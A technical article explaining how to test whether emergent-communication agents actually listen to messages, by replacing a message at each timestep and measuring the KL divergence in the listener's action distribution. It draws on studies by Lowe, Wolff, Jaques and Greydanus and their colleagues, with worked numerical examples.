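# Perturbing a communication channel to find the timesteps at which it changes an agent's actions

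## Why the message has to be changed and not only observed

Perturbing a communication channel is a way to test artificial agents that send each other messages. An analyst replaces the message a trained agent is about to receive, keeps the rest of its input the same, and measures how much its choice of action shifts. Repeating this at every step of a recorded run shows where in the run the messages matter. The method belongs to research on emergent communication, in which researchers give agents a channel whose symbols have no fixed meaning and then train them on a task. The symbols acquire any meaning they have during training, so researchers have to study the agents' behaviour and networks to find out whether they communicate.

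### Two agents and two balls

Most of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns a task from rewards. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this process as a loop over timesteps. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action, and the environment receives the action and returns a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, the objective from which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts. An episode is one complete run, from the first timestep to the last.

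*Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the video game Pong so that two agents each slide a paddle up and down the same wall while two balls fly towards it. Each agent can see the balls but not the other agent. A catch earns a reward, while a miss gives both agents a penalty and ends the episode. Sometimes either agent could catch both balls by itself. But if the balls arrive at the same moment at opposite ends of the wall, the agents have to split them, and they lose if they both go for the same one.

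Agents can use messages to decide which of them goes where. One agent, the speaker, sends a symbol or a short string of symbols, and the other agent, the listener, receives it at the next timestep. The communication channel is the part of the listener's input that carries this message, separate from its observation of the balls. In the two-ball game each agent both sends and receives messages, so "speaker" and "listener" refer to roles in a single exchange.

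At each timestep, these policies output a probability for every available action, say 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down, and the agent's move is drawn at random from this action distribution. The analyst can read the distribution directly from the network, and so can see the probability of up fall from 0.9 to 0.6 even if the agent moves up both times.

### What a log of messages leaves open

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) splits the question of whether agents communicate into two. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if a message from another agent changes what it does. If π(o, m) is the listener's policy given observation o and message m, then positive listening holds when, for some message m, the distance between π(o, m) and π(o, 0) is greater than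 zero, where 0 is a blank, all-zero message. The distance covers the whole course of behaviour the agent can expect to follow, so a change that appears ten timesteps later also counts.

Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents with a channel will satisfy both definitions to some degree, and *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes positive listening as a relatively weak requirement. In practice, a researcher needs to measure how much signalling and how much listening there is.

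A researcher can detect signalling from a log of past episodes by counting how often each message occurs with each observation or action and checking whether the counts differ from chance. Listening is harder to show because it requires a causal claim, that the listener would have acted differently if the message had been different. The log only records what the listener did after receiving the actual message.

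A log of the speaker's messages and the listener's actions can show a correlation even when the messages have no effect on the actions. Suppose the two paddle agents have settled on a convention in training in which the first takes whichever ball will land first and the second takes the other. The first agent also sends symbol A whenever it heads up and symbol B whenever it heads down. In the log, the second agent moves down every time A is sent. Yet it may be choosing its moves entirely from the positions of the balls, which it can see for itself. In that case, it would still move down if B replaced A in its channel, and the message and the action would be correlated only because both depend on where the balls are.

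The log can mislead in the other direction as well. Lowe and colleagues describe a game with two actions per player and payoffs that change at random from round to round. One agent always announces truthfully what it will do, and the other picks the best reply. This listener could hardly be more attentive. But the best reply to "I will play 1" is action 1 under some payoffs and action 2 under others, about equally often, so over many rounds the announcements show no correlation at all with the listener's actions. A score that relies on such counts, which the literature calls instantaneous coordination, comes out at zero in expectation. If instead one holds a single round's payoffs fixed and changes the announcement, the best reply flips in about half of all rounds. (In the other half, one action is better for the listener whatever the speaker does.)

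Lowe and colleagues count positive instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of listening. The paddle agents' convention suggests that this is too weak a test wherever both agents can see the same thing.

### Changing the message by hand

Intervening on a variable means setting it directly instead of waiting for it to vary. When the analyst replaces the message in the channel but keeps the observation the same, the balls are the same in both cases, so they can no longer explain any difference in what the listener does.

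Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to train agents, rewarding a speaker for messages that shift other agents' actions. They phrase the question from the speaker's side: "How would j's action change if I had acted differently in this situation?" An intervention in the usual statistical sense estimates an average effect over many situations, but this question requires a counterfactual, which changes one thing in a single situation that occurred and keeps everything else the same. Nobody can do that with two people in conversation, since the moment has passed, but it is routine with a neural network because the analyst knows all of its inputs, can store their values at every timestep, and can run the network again with one of them altered.

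*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a simple version of this test, with agents that learned to use human-chosen words while hunting prey. The experimenters typed in messages such as "north" and plotted how each action's probability changed compared with no message. Agents that were told of prey to the north moved north more often. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already tended to move left when they received no message. An observer who only watched them go left after "west" would have overestimated the message's effect.

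Comparing two action distributions takes a number for how far apart they are, and the usual one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). If P is the distribution under the original message and Q the distribution under the replacement, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

with the sum running over all actions a. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

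Suppose the listener in the two-ball game has probabilities of 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down when it receives the message that goes with the speaker heading down. The analyst swaps in the opposite message, and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence of the original distribution from the new one is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.354 − 0.208, which is about 1.15 nats. This number is a sensitivity score, which measures how far the listener's action distribution moves when its message changes. If the swap had moved the probabilities only to 0.88 and 0.12, the score would have been 0.002 nats. The order of the distributions matters, and reversing them in the first example gives 1.36 nats.

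### Messages that predict actions and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in trained agents, and their study is the main historical reason for testing channels by intervention. They reviewed the scores then in use and found that most measured signalling, and only instantaneous coordination was meant to measure listening.

Their agents played matrix games, in which two agents each pick an action and the pair of actions determines each agent's reward. The agents' interests only partly overlap. Before they act, one agent, chosen at random, sends a symbol, and the other sees it and sends one back. Both then act at once. Sending a message carries no penalty. Both agents see both payoff tables, and neither remembers earlier rounds. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols available respectively.

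With the same payoffs in every round, no communication emerged. The agents settled on a single action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled through their actions. This is not surprising, because an agent that always faces the same payoffs can adapt to its opponent's habits directly. So the researchers drew every payoff anew each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This makes the opponent's move harder to guess, so a hint about it should be more useful.

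Under random payoffs, the agents appeared to communicate. The evidence was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It measures, in nats, how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action. Speaker consistency was 0.202, 0.510 and 0.541 in the games with 2, 4 and 8 actions. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions (0.693, 1.386 and 2.079), so the agents reached 26% to 37% of the maximum. Random messages scored 0.016 or less. In the smallest game, a plot of the policies showed one of the agents clearly signalling its next action.

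Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent still produced a message, but the other agent received a symbol drawn uniformly at random instead, so the messages sent could not affect anyone. They also trained agents with separate networks for actions and messages, and agents whose message output received no training. Speaker consistency, in nats with the standard error over ten training runs, was as follows:

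| Training condition | 2x2 | 4x4 | 8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 ± 0.040 | 0.510 ± 0.094 | 0.541 ± 0.090 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 ± 0.038 | 0.487 ± 0.051 | 0.597 ± 0.091 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 ± 0.033 | 0.428 ± 0.025 | 0.686 ± 0.049 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.124 ± 0.011 | 0.020 ± 0.019 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference. Agents whose messages went nowhere "announced" their actions as reliably as agents whose messages arrived.

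The correlation between message and action comes from how the networks are built. In the ordinary design, the payoffs and messages pass through two shared layers, and separate linear outputs then produce the action and the message. A linear output can pick the right action only if the shared layers have already grouped the inputs by action. The message output receives the same grouped inputs, so it tends to give different messages for different actions, even if its weights are random. The row for the untrained message output supports this, since its values are in the same range as those of the ordinary agents. Giving the message its own network removes the shared layers and most of the correlation. Lowe and colleagues write that the correlation disappears completely, which is fair for the smallest and largest games but slightly too strong for the 4x4 games, where 0.124 nats remain, about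 a quarter of the ordinary value.

The researchers found the same pattern when they gave the agents a memory of the previous five rounds and a different learning algorithm. Speaker consistency stayed positive with scrambled messages and fell almost to zero with separate networks.

The agents did not use the hints about their opponent's action that the messages contained. To see why, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict that action with and without the opponent's message. Leaving the message out did not significantly lower the accuracy, because the payoff tables, which both agents could see, already contained the same information. The rewards fit this explanation. In the 2x2 games the average reward was 1.43 with ordinary messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones, and in the larger games the gap was similarly small and well within the error.

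### The intervention, and an oddity in its numbers

Scrambling shows that signalling can arise with no listener, but not that the ordinary agents failed to listen. To test whether they listened, Lowe and colleagues intervened on the messages and computed a score called the causal influence of communication (CIC).

For each test game, they hold the payoffs fixed and feed the listener every symbol the speaker could send, one at a time. They record the listener's action distribution for each symbol and weight it by the probability that the speaker would send that symbol. CIC is the mutual information between message and action, computed from these weighted distributions. Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula but gets its probabilities by counting across many games. CIC gets them by changing the message within one game, so changing payoffs can neither create a dependence between message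 and action nor hide one.

This mutual information is also an average of KL divergences, one for each message. Each divergence measures how far the listener's action distribution given that message is from its average distribution over all messages. If the two messages in the two-ball example are equally likely, the listener's average distribution is 0.55 for up and 0.45 for down, and the CIC is about 0.28 nats.

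The published results cover 1,000 test games per trained pair, over five training runs. The paper does not report the excess in the fifth column, which is calculated here by subtraction.

| Game | Symbols | Reported minimum | Reported average | Excess | Games within 2% of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4x4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8x8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

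The average of 1.408 nats is more than twice the maximum the formula allows in a game with two actions. A message cannot remove more uncertainty about an action than there is, and with two actions there is at most 0.693 nats. The reported minimum is also odd. The paper explains it as the value when changing the message has no effect, but the printed formula gives zero in that case. If every message leads to the same action distribution, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and every term is zero.

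The minimums, 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the number of symbols in each channel. A constant of this size would appear if the calculation treated all symbols as equally likely and divided by their probability once too often, but that is a guess. Whatever the cause, the sensible reading is the excess over the minimum, which is roughly 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats. On that reading, the conclusion of Lowe and colleagues still holds that in the vast majority of games, the message had almost no effect on what the other agent did. Comparing the published values with a CIC from another study requires subtracting the minimum first.

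It is less certain how far the finding extends beyond matrix games. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same spurious signalling could occur wherever actions and messages are computed from shared layers, which is a common design, but they do not claim that it will occur often. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats the general lesson that informative messages do not guarantee communication, because the receiver may be ignoring them. Researchers still use the distinction between signalling and listening. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies positive signalling, positive listening and CIC to language models that exchange internal vectors instead of text.

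In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language models play 2x2 games, closely parallel to the matrix games, while exchanging bare numbers. They treat structure in the messages and sensitivity in the receiver as separate things to establish. The receivers' actions depended measurably on numbers that the other agent had produced, while random numbers injected from outside had no such effect in single-round play. So signalling does not always come with listening, and only a test on the receiving side can show whether it does.

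### From whether to when

Lowe and colleagues report CIC as an average over games, and that average can be near zero even if the message mattered a good deal on a few occasions. In the 2x2 games, about 11% of test games had a CIC more than 2% above the minimum. If those games accounted for the entire excess of 0.022 nats, their own average would be around 0.2 nats, slightly below the value for the paddle agent that switches from mostly up to mostly down.

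In tasks that run over many timesteps, this unevenness may well be the normal case. Jaques and colleagues tracked the influence of messages through episodes of two games in which agents gather apples. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. They found a strong link between the speaker's symbol and the listener's next action only when they restricted the analysis to timesteps with at least average influence. The reason may be similar to what happens in the two-ball game. For most of an episode, the listener can see which ball to go for, so a message adds nothing. But when the balls come in at opposite ends of the wall, the right move depends for a few timesteps on what the other agent is about to do. A single score for the whole episode blends those few timesteps with all the others. It is more useful to know at which timesteps the channel matters, and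 finding them requires replacing the message one timestep at a time.

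## Running the test on an agent without memory

Wolff and colleagues, who built the two-ball game, ran this test on trained agents in two games. Their agents have no memory of earlier timesteps, which makes the test about as simple as it can be.

### Two games in which messages matter some of the time

Wolff and colleagues call the two-ball game Multi-Agent Pong. In their other game, Collectors, two agents move around and collect targets. Up to three targets can be available at once, so it helps if the agents agree on which target each will collect.

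Researchers more often use a reference game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. The game is a single exchange, so looking for the moments at which the channel matters would be pointless. Without the message, the listener can only guess. Wolff and colleagues instead designed their two games so that agents can do moderately well without communicating but have to communicate to do as well as possible.

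Each agent's policy is a feed-forward network, which keeps no information from one timestep to the next. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. At every timestep, the network takes in the agent's observation and the message its partner sent one timestep earlier, and it outputs a move and a message. A message consists of one or more tokens, up to three in Pong and four in Collectors. The vocabulary also has three tokens in Pong and four in Collectors. The researchers trained separate agents for different message lengths.

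In Pong, agents with a channel reached a reward of more than 100, while agents without one levelled off at about 25. In Collectors, the average reward was up to 40 with a channel and about 10 without one. Longer messages did not help in Pong, which makes sense if the agents mainly need to settle who takes which ball, because a single token can carry that. In Collectors, longer messages slowed learning, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of outputs the agent has to choose between.

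These gains are measured over whole episodes and don't show whether the messages caused them, since agents with a channel might have found a better strategy for some other reason. To check, Wolff and colleagues tracked the channel's saliency during training. Saliency measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in an input. They counted a message as important if the normalised saliency of at least one of its tokens reached 0.8. The number of important messages rose over training, closely in line with the agents' success. The pattern was less clear for longer messages, partly because a message with more tokens has more chances for one of them to score high by accident. The researchers recommend saliency only for exploration. To study the channel within an episode, they replaced messages.

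### The procedure

An analyst scores an episode in six steps:

1. Let the trained agents play one episode as usual, and store the listener's complete input at every timestep.
2. Take the input from timestep t and split it into the part that comes from the environment, o_t, and the part that carries the message, m_t.
3. Run the listener's network on o_t and m_t and note the action distribution, π(o_t, m_t).
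4. Keep o_t fixed, put each of the other possible messages in place of m_t in turn, and note the action distribution for each.
5. Compute the KL divergence of the original distribution from each of the new ones, and keep the largest.
6. Do the same for every other timestep, and plot the results over time.

In symbols, the sensitivity score at timestep t is

S(t) = max D( π(o_t, m_t) ‖ π(o_t, m′) ),

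with the maximum running over all messages m′ other than m_t.

Taking the maximum makes the score high if any message could have changed the listener's behaviour. This matters because two tokens may have the same effect on the listener. Swapping one for the other would then give a score of zero, even at a timestep where a third token would have sent the agent the opposite way.

The analyst takes a finished episode and feeds the agent its stored inputs again, with only the chosen message changed. This report calls the method recorded replay. Because the recording never changes, the analyst can score the timesteps in any order or all at once. In Pong and Collectors, both agents receive messages, so the analyst can run the procedure once for each agent and get two curves for the same episode.

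The channel delays each message by one timestep, which affects how to read these curves. The listener's input at timestep 50 contains the message the speaker sent at timestep 49. If the score is high at 50, an analyst who wants to know what the speaker was responding to should look at the speaker's observation at 49.

The test takes little computation when messages are short. With one-token messages in Pong, each timestep takes three runs of the network, one with the original token and one with each of the other two. Wolff and colleagues applied the test to 300,000 recorded timesteps to gather data for decoding the messages. At three runs per timestep, that would be 900,000 runs, which is little work for a network of this size.

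### An example with three actions

Suppose a listener can move up, stay still or move down, and the speaker can send token A, B or C. In the recorded episode, the listener received A at both timesteps below. At the first, the two balls are about to arrive far apart. At the second, only one ball is close, and it is clearly the listener's to catch.

| Timestep | Token | Up | Stay | Down | KL divergence (nats) |
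|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A (actual) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Coordination | B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Coordination | C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Quiet | A (actual) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
| Quiet | B | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.0027 |
| Quiet | C | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |

For token B at the coordination timestep, the calculation is 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.10) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.15) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.75). The three terms are 1.664, 0 and −0.135, which sum to about 1.53 nats. Token C lowers the listener's probability of going up only to 0.60, and its divergence is about 0.09 nats. The timestep's score is the larger of the two divergences, 1.53.

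At the quiet timestep, token B gives 0.0202 − 0.0094 − 0.0081, or about 0.0027 nats, and token C gives even less. The score is therefore about 0.003, more than 500 times smaller than at the coordination timestep. Wolff and colleagues set their threshold at 0.02 nats, so only the coordination timestep would count as critical.

The listener most likely goes up at both timesteps. What sets them apart is what it would have done after token B.

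### Why the score is exact

After training, the listener's network is a fixed function that maps the observation and message at one timestep to an action distribution. Running it on o_t and token B therefore gives the distribution the agent would have had at that timestep if B had arrived, and repeating the test on the same recording gives the same result.

Reading the distribution directly also avoids a lot of sampling. An analyst who could only count moves would need about 2,000 draws for each token before the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 at the quiet timestep reached two standard errors.

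The lack of memory also makes it clear when a message affects the listener's actions, because the listener can use a message only at the timestep when it receives it. The speaker therefore has to keep sending the message for as long as the listener needs it. An agent with memory could store information from a message and use it ten timesteps later. Replacing the message it receives at that later timestep would leave the stored information in place, so the score could be low even though the agent was acting on something its partner had sent.

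The environment can partly substitute for memory. Once the listener has moved its paddle most of the way towards the upper ball, the paddle's position may be enough to keep it moving that way whatever token comes next. If so, messages would affect the listener's actions for a few timesteps while the agents are still deciding, then stop affecting them before the balls land.

Some designs give a policy without memory the last few observations and messages as a single input. The analyst then has to decide whether to replace only the newest message or all of them. The calculation is exact either way, but replacing only the newest measures the effect of that message given the older ones, while replacing all of them measures their combined effect.

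The score is exact only for the immediate effect, which is the change in the action chosen at the timestep when the analyst replaces the message. If token B had really arrived, the listener might have moved down, its next observation would have shown the paddle lower on the wall, and the two agents might have gone for different balls. The listener might also have sent the speaker a different reply. These delayed effects can occur even though neither agent has memory. They do not appear in the scores for later timesteps, because those scores use inputs from the original episode. To measure them, the analyst must re-run the episode with the replaced message and let the environment and both agents react to it.

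### Spikes within an episode

Wolff and colleagues plotted the score over one episode of Multi-Agent Pong, using agents that send a single token at a time. The plot has sharp spikes where the channel's influence rises and then falls. They found similar behaviour in Collectors, except that the agents communicated more often. This may be because the agents have several targets to divide up, so they need to decide who goes where more often.

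From these plots and a further test with random messages, the researchers conclude that the agents use the channel only when they need to coordinate. They find this surprising because the agents face no penalty for using it. In reference games, getting agents to communicate sparingly often requires adding such a penalty during training.

These agents may have needed no penalty because ordinary reward is enough to make an agent listen selectively. Although sending a message doesn't reduce the reward, reacting to one at the wrong time can. At the quiet timestep in the example, the listener should go up whichever token it receives. If it tended to go down after token B, it would sometimes miss the ball, so training should reduce this tendency until the action distributions for the three tokens are nearly the same. When the balls arrive far apart, whether the listener should go up depends on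 the token, so training should keep the distributions different.

The same argument does not apply to the speaker. Wolff and colleagues also claim that the agents send meaningful messages only in states where they have to coordinate, but the sensitivity score cannot establish that. At timesteps with low scores, the speaker could be signalling to a listener that ignores it, as in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues. Ruling this out would require measuring signalling at those timesteps.

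The score uses only action distributions, so a spike does not by itself show that two balls were about to land far apart and the agents needed to coordinate. One way to check would be to compare the scores at timesteps when a single agent could still catch both balls with the scores at all other timesteps. If the spikes do reflect a need to coordinate, as the researchers think, nearly all the high scores should occur when one agent could not catch both.

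### Two details the paper leaves open

Wolff and colleagues do not specify how they replaced messages of several tokens, or whether they included the listener's own outgoing message in the KL divergence. Both details are needed to repeat the test exactly.

The first gap does not affect the published Pong plot, where each message is one token and has only two alternatives. With three tokens per message, Pong has 27 possible messages, and so 26 alternatives. With four tokens per message, Collectors has 256 possible messages and 255 alternatives. An analyst could try them all, or save time by changing one token at a time, which takes only 6 replacements in Pong and 12 in Collectors.

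Changing one token at a time can never give a higher score than trying every possible message, because the full set includes every message it tries. It can give a much lower score, though. Suppose a listener goes down after the message BB and up after AA, AB or BA. If the actual message was AA, changing either token alone has no effect, so the score is close to zero. The full set also includes BB, which makes the listener go down, so trying every message gives a much higher score.

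The second gap affects messages of any length. At each timestep the network puts out a move and a message, and both may depend on the message that has just come in. If the network gives them separate, independent distributions, as is common, the KL divergence for the whole output is the sum of the two parts:

D(whole output) = D(move) + D(outgoing message).

If the researchers used the whole output, a timestep could score high because the incoming token changed the listener's reply and not its move. Suppose the paddle's action distribution stays the same, but the probabilities of the three outgoing tokens go from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The score would be about 1.46 nats, nearly as much as at the coordination timestep in the example. A change in the reply can matter for the task, but it is a different finding from a change in movement, so reporting the two parts separately avoids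 ambiguity.

The public code does not settle either point, because the project's GitHub account, microcosmAI, listed no repository for Pong or Collectors as of June 2026. It did have one for a related project in which two simulated robots learn a predefined language. There also seems to be no later version of the paper with more detail. Bruni, one of the paper's four authors, lists two 2024 titles by the same four people in *Publications*, his online list. Both are apparently versions of the same work, and neither has a journal or conference attached.

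### From blurred pixels to swapped messages

Researchers applied the same idea to images before messages. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which Wolff and colleagues cite, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues studied agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. They blurred a small region of one frame, ran the agent on the altered frame, and measured how much its output changed. They repeated this for every fifth pixel across and down, which produced 256 blurred versions of each 80 by 80 pixel frame. The result was a map of the regions that the agent's choice of action depended on.

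Such maps can correct an impression from watching an agent play. The Pong agent in this study won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. As the agent lined up this shot, blurring its own paddle changed its output a lot, but blurring the ball hardly did. The opponent and the ball moved in a completely predictable way, so the agent seems to have learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this one opponent. The researchers had first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

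Most earlier maps of this kind relied on gradients, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Greydanus and colleagues object that the change a gradient indicates may have no physical meaning, whereas blurring the ball amounts to making the agent less certain where the ball is. Their objection also applies to tokens, because a speaker can send A or B but nothing in between. The effect of a tiny change to A's encoding may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when B arrives instead. This is a good reason to prefer replacing messages to gradient-based saliency, even though the latter takes less computation.

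The Atari study also included a test with a known answer. The researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the screen that showed the move an expert agent would most likely make, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. A control group got random hints. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly differed, because the first group depended on the hint pixels. One could check a communication channel in a similar way by building a game in which the listener needs messages only at known timesteps, and seeing whether the score spikes there.

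The Atari study differs from the channel test in two ways. First, its score is half the squared distance between the logits with and without the blur, where logits are the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps, but adding the same amount to every logit produces a score above zero even though the probabilities stay the same. The KL divergence between the action distributions is zero in that case. Second, the Atari agents had memory, and the researchers blurred only the newest frame. A region could therefore seem unimportant because the agent already had what it needed from earlier frames. Wolff and colleagues avoided this problem by using agents without memory.

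The Atari maps mainly compare regions of the same frame, whereas Wolff and colleagues always alter the same part of the input, the message, and compare timesteps.

The image method is still in use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to an inner layer of the network instead of the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three works that build on it and reports a recommendation to first work out which type of perturbation suits the task. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because covering part of a picture with a grey square removes information but also adds edges and a colour that were not there before. These additions might make an image classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant. Replacing a message poses the same problem, because the replacement may carry information of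 its own.

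## Choosing the replacement message, the score and the threshold

Before running the test, an analyst has to choose what to put in the channel, how to measure the listener's response, and how large a response makes a timestep critical. Wolff and colleagues tried alternative messages, kept the largest KL divergence, and set the threshold at 0.02 nats. Other choices test for different things and can identify different timesteps as critical in the same episode.

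### What to put in the channel

Trying every possible message finds the largest effect that any message could have had, and it requires only the listener's network, not the speaker's. But the number of possible messages grows exponentially with message length. A vocabulary of V tokens and a message length of L give V^L messages, which is 27 in Pong and 256 in Collectors. Ten tokens and a length of eight would give 100 million.

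Most of these messages may also be ones that the speaker never sends. If so, they are off-distribution (unlike the inputs the listener saw in training), and the listener's response to them may be arbitrary. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026) reports a result that may illustrate this. In its game, a sender hears a sound and describes it in a string of bits, and a receiver picks the matching picture from several candidates. With ten-bit messages, the researchers separated the bits that nearly always had the same value from those that varied, then flipped some of each. Flipping the varying bits hardly affected the receiver's accuracy, while flipping the near-constant ones reduced it sharply. For hearts, one of the object classes, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy to about 16%, the level of guessing.

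Pitzer and Mihai conclude that the near-constant bits carry most of the information about the class, and that the role of a bit depends on the bits around it. But the last bit was also consistently 0 in the messages for the other classes, so it could not have helped the receiver tell the classes apart. Setting it to 1 probably produced a message the receiver had never received, and the drop in accuracy may only show how the network reacts to unfamiliar input. This problem is especially serious for a score that takes the maximum over all messages, because it keeps the largest response however unusual the message. One remedy is to try only messages that the speaker sends reasonably often, say in at least 1% of the logged timesteps.

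Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero may cause a network to fail even if the messages contain no useful information. An all-zero message may therefore not show what the listener would do without any message, although the paper's definition of positive listening uses one.

A small example shows how this can happen. Networks usually receive a token as a one-hot vector, so A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). Suppose a listener's preference for up over down, x, is a number that depends on its observation plus a weight for the token, and the probability of up is 1/(1 + e^−x). If the weight is 2 for all three tokens, the choice of token makes no difference. When the observation contributes −1, the preference is 1 and the probability of up is 0.73. An all-zero message adds no weight, so the preference falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The KL divergence between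 the two action distributions is 0.46 nats, more than 20 times the threshold of Wolff and colleagues, even though the choice of token never affects this listener's actions.

Training does not prevent this. Exactly one token always arrives, so a weight shared by all tokens acts as a constant, and the network can store part of any constant it needs in that weight.

Zeros are a reasonable replacement if the listener also received them in training. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* defines listening by comparison with a silence message, which is one of the possible messages. If the speaker sometimes sends it during training, the listener learns how to respond to it. Otherwise, it is safer to train a separate listener without messages, as Lowe and colleagues recommend.

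In a channel that carries tokens, random noise can mean random numbers or random tokens. Random numbers are as unfamiliar to the listener as zeros, but random tokens are symbols it knows, and averaging over several of them measures its response to a typical wrong message. At the coordination timestep in the three-action example, the divergences were 1.53 nats for token B and 0.09 for token C, which average 0.81. If the random draw can also return the original token A, a third of the draws change nothing and the average falls to 0.54, so a study should report which version it used.

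Replacing messages with random tokens makes rare messages as frequent as common ones. Shuffling avoids this by substituting a message that the speaker sent in another episode, or that another agent sent, so common messages still come up more often than rare ones. Shuffling breaks only the connection between the message and the situation. A familiar message can still be odd in its new setting, for instance if it concerns two distant balls and arrives when only one ball is nearby.

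*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) used several such controls to isolate different things. The agents move around a grid, each towards its own goal, and have to avoid colliding. Before every move, nearby agents exchange messages in four rounds. Each agent has an intent, five numbers that represent how strongly it favours each of its five actions. The intent starts random, and the agent updates it in every round. A message is the sum of two parts, one computed from the current intent and one consisting of features that the network learned to send.

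The researchers kept the trained networks fixed and altered only what the agents received from each other:

- They removed one part of the message, which tests whether the receivers rely on that part.
- They froze the intent in the messages at its random initial value, while each agent went on updating its own. This tests whether receivers need the latest intents. Random initial values might be enough if, say, two agents meet in a corridor and only need some way to decide who goes first.
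- They shuffled whole messages among the agents, which tests whether it matters which agent a message came from.

On maze maps, removing the learned features lowered the success rate only a little, but removing the intent lowered it sharply as the number of agents grew. The warning about zeros applies here too, because the receivers were not trained on messages without an intent. A frozen intent is less unfamiliar, since the receivers get initial intents in the first round before every move. The success rate measures whether every agent reached its goal by the end of an episode, so it cannot show at which timesteps the messages mattered. An analyst could identify those timesteps by making the same replacements one timestep at a time and comparing action distributions. Mismatched messages also serve as controls for language-model agents.

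The last option is to sample the replacement from the speaker's own message probabilities, which the analyst gets by running the speaker's network on its observation from the previous timestep. Lowe and colleagues suggest this when there are too many messages to try them all. The replacements then fit both the situation and the listener's training. But if the speaker sends A with a probability of 0.98, only one draw in 50 gives a different message, so sampling could easily miss a token that would have changed the listener's action.

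For short messages, trying every message the speaker actually uses seems the best default, because it takes little compute and cannot miss a large effect that any of them has. For long messages, shuffled messages are a sensible substitute.

### Six scores for the same two timesteps

The three-action example also shows how much the choice of score matters. At the coordination timestep, the listener mostly goes up after token A, which it actually received, but would mostly go down after token B. At the quiet timestep, the token hardly changes what the listener does. Where a score depends on the speaker's habits, the table lists those habits.

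| Score | Coordination | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest KL divergence (nats) | 1.53 | 0.003 |
| Mutual information, all tokens equally likely (nats) | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| Mutual information, A sent with probability 0.98 (nats) | 0.019 | 0.00004 |
| Influence of token A, sent with probability 0.98 (nats) | 0.0006 | below 0.000001 |
| Largest L1 distance | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| Most likely action changes | yes | no |

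Every score ranks the coordination timestep higher, but the scores differ greatly in size. With the 0.98 speaker, a mutual information threshold of 0.02 nats would miss the coordination timestep.

That mutual information is the CIC for a single timestep. If A has a probability of 0.98 and B and C have 0.01 each, the listener's average distribution is 0.791 for up, 0.1515 for stay and 0.0575 for down. The KL divergence from this average is 0.0006 nats for A, 1.72 for B and 0.094 for C. Weighting each divergence by the token's probability gives

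0.98 · 0.0006 + 0.01 · 1.72 + 0.01 · 0.094 ≈ 0.019.

This result is consistent with a largest KL divergence of 1.53 because token B would turn the listener around, but the speaker hardly ever sends it in this situation. The largest KL divergence measures the strongest effect any message could have on the listener, while the mutual information also accounts for how likely the speaker is to send each message.

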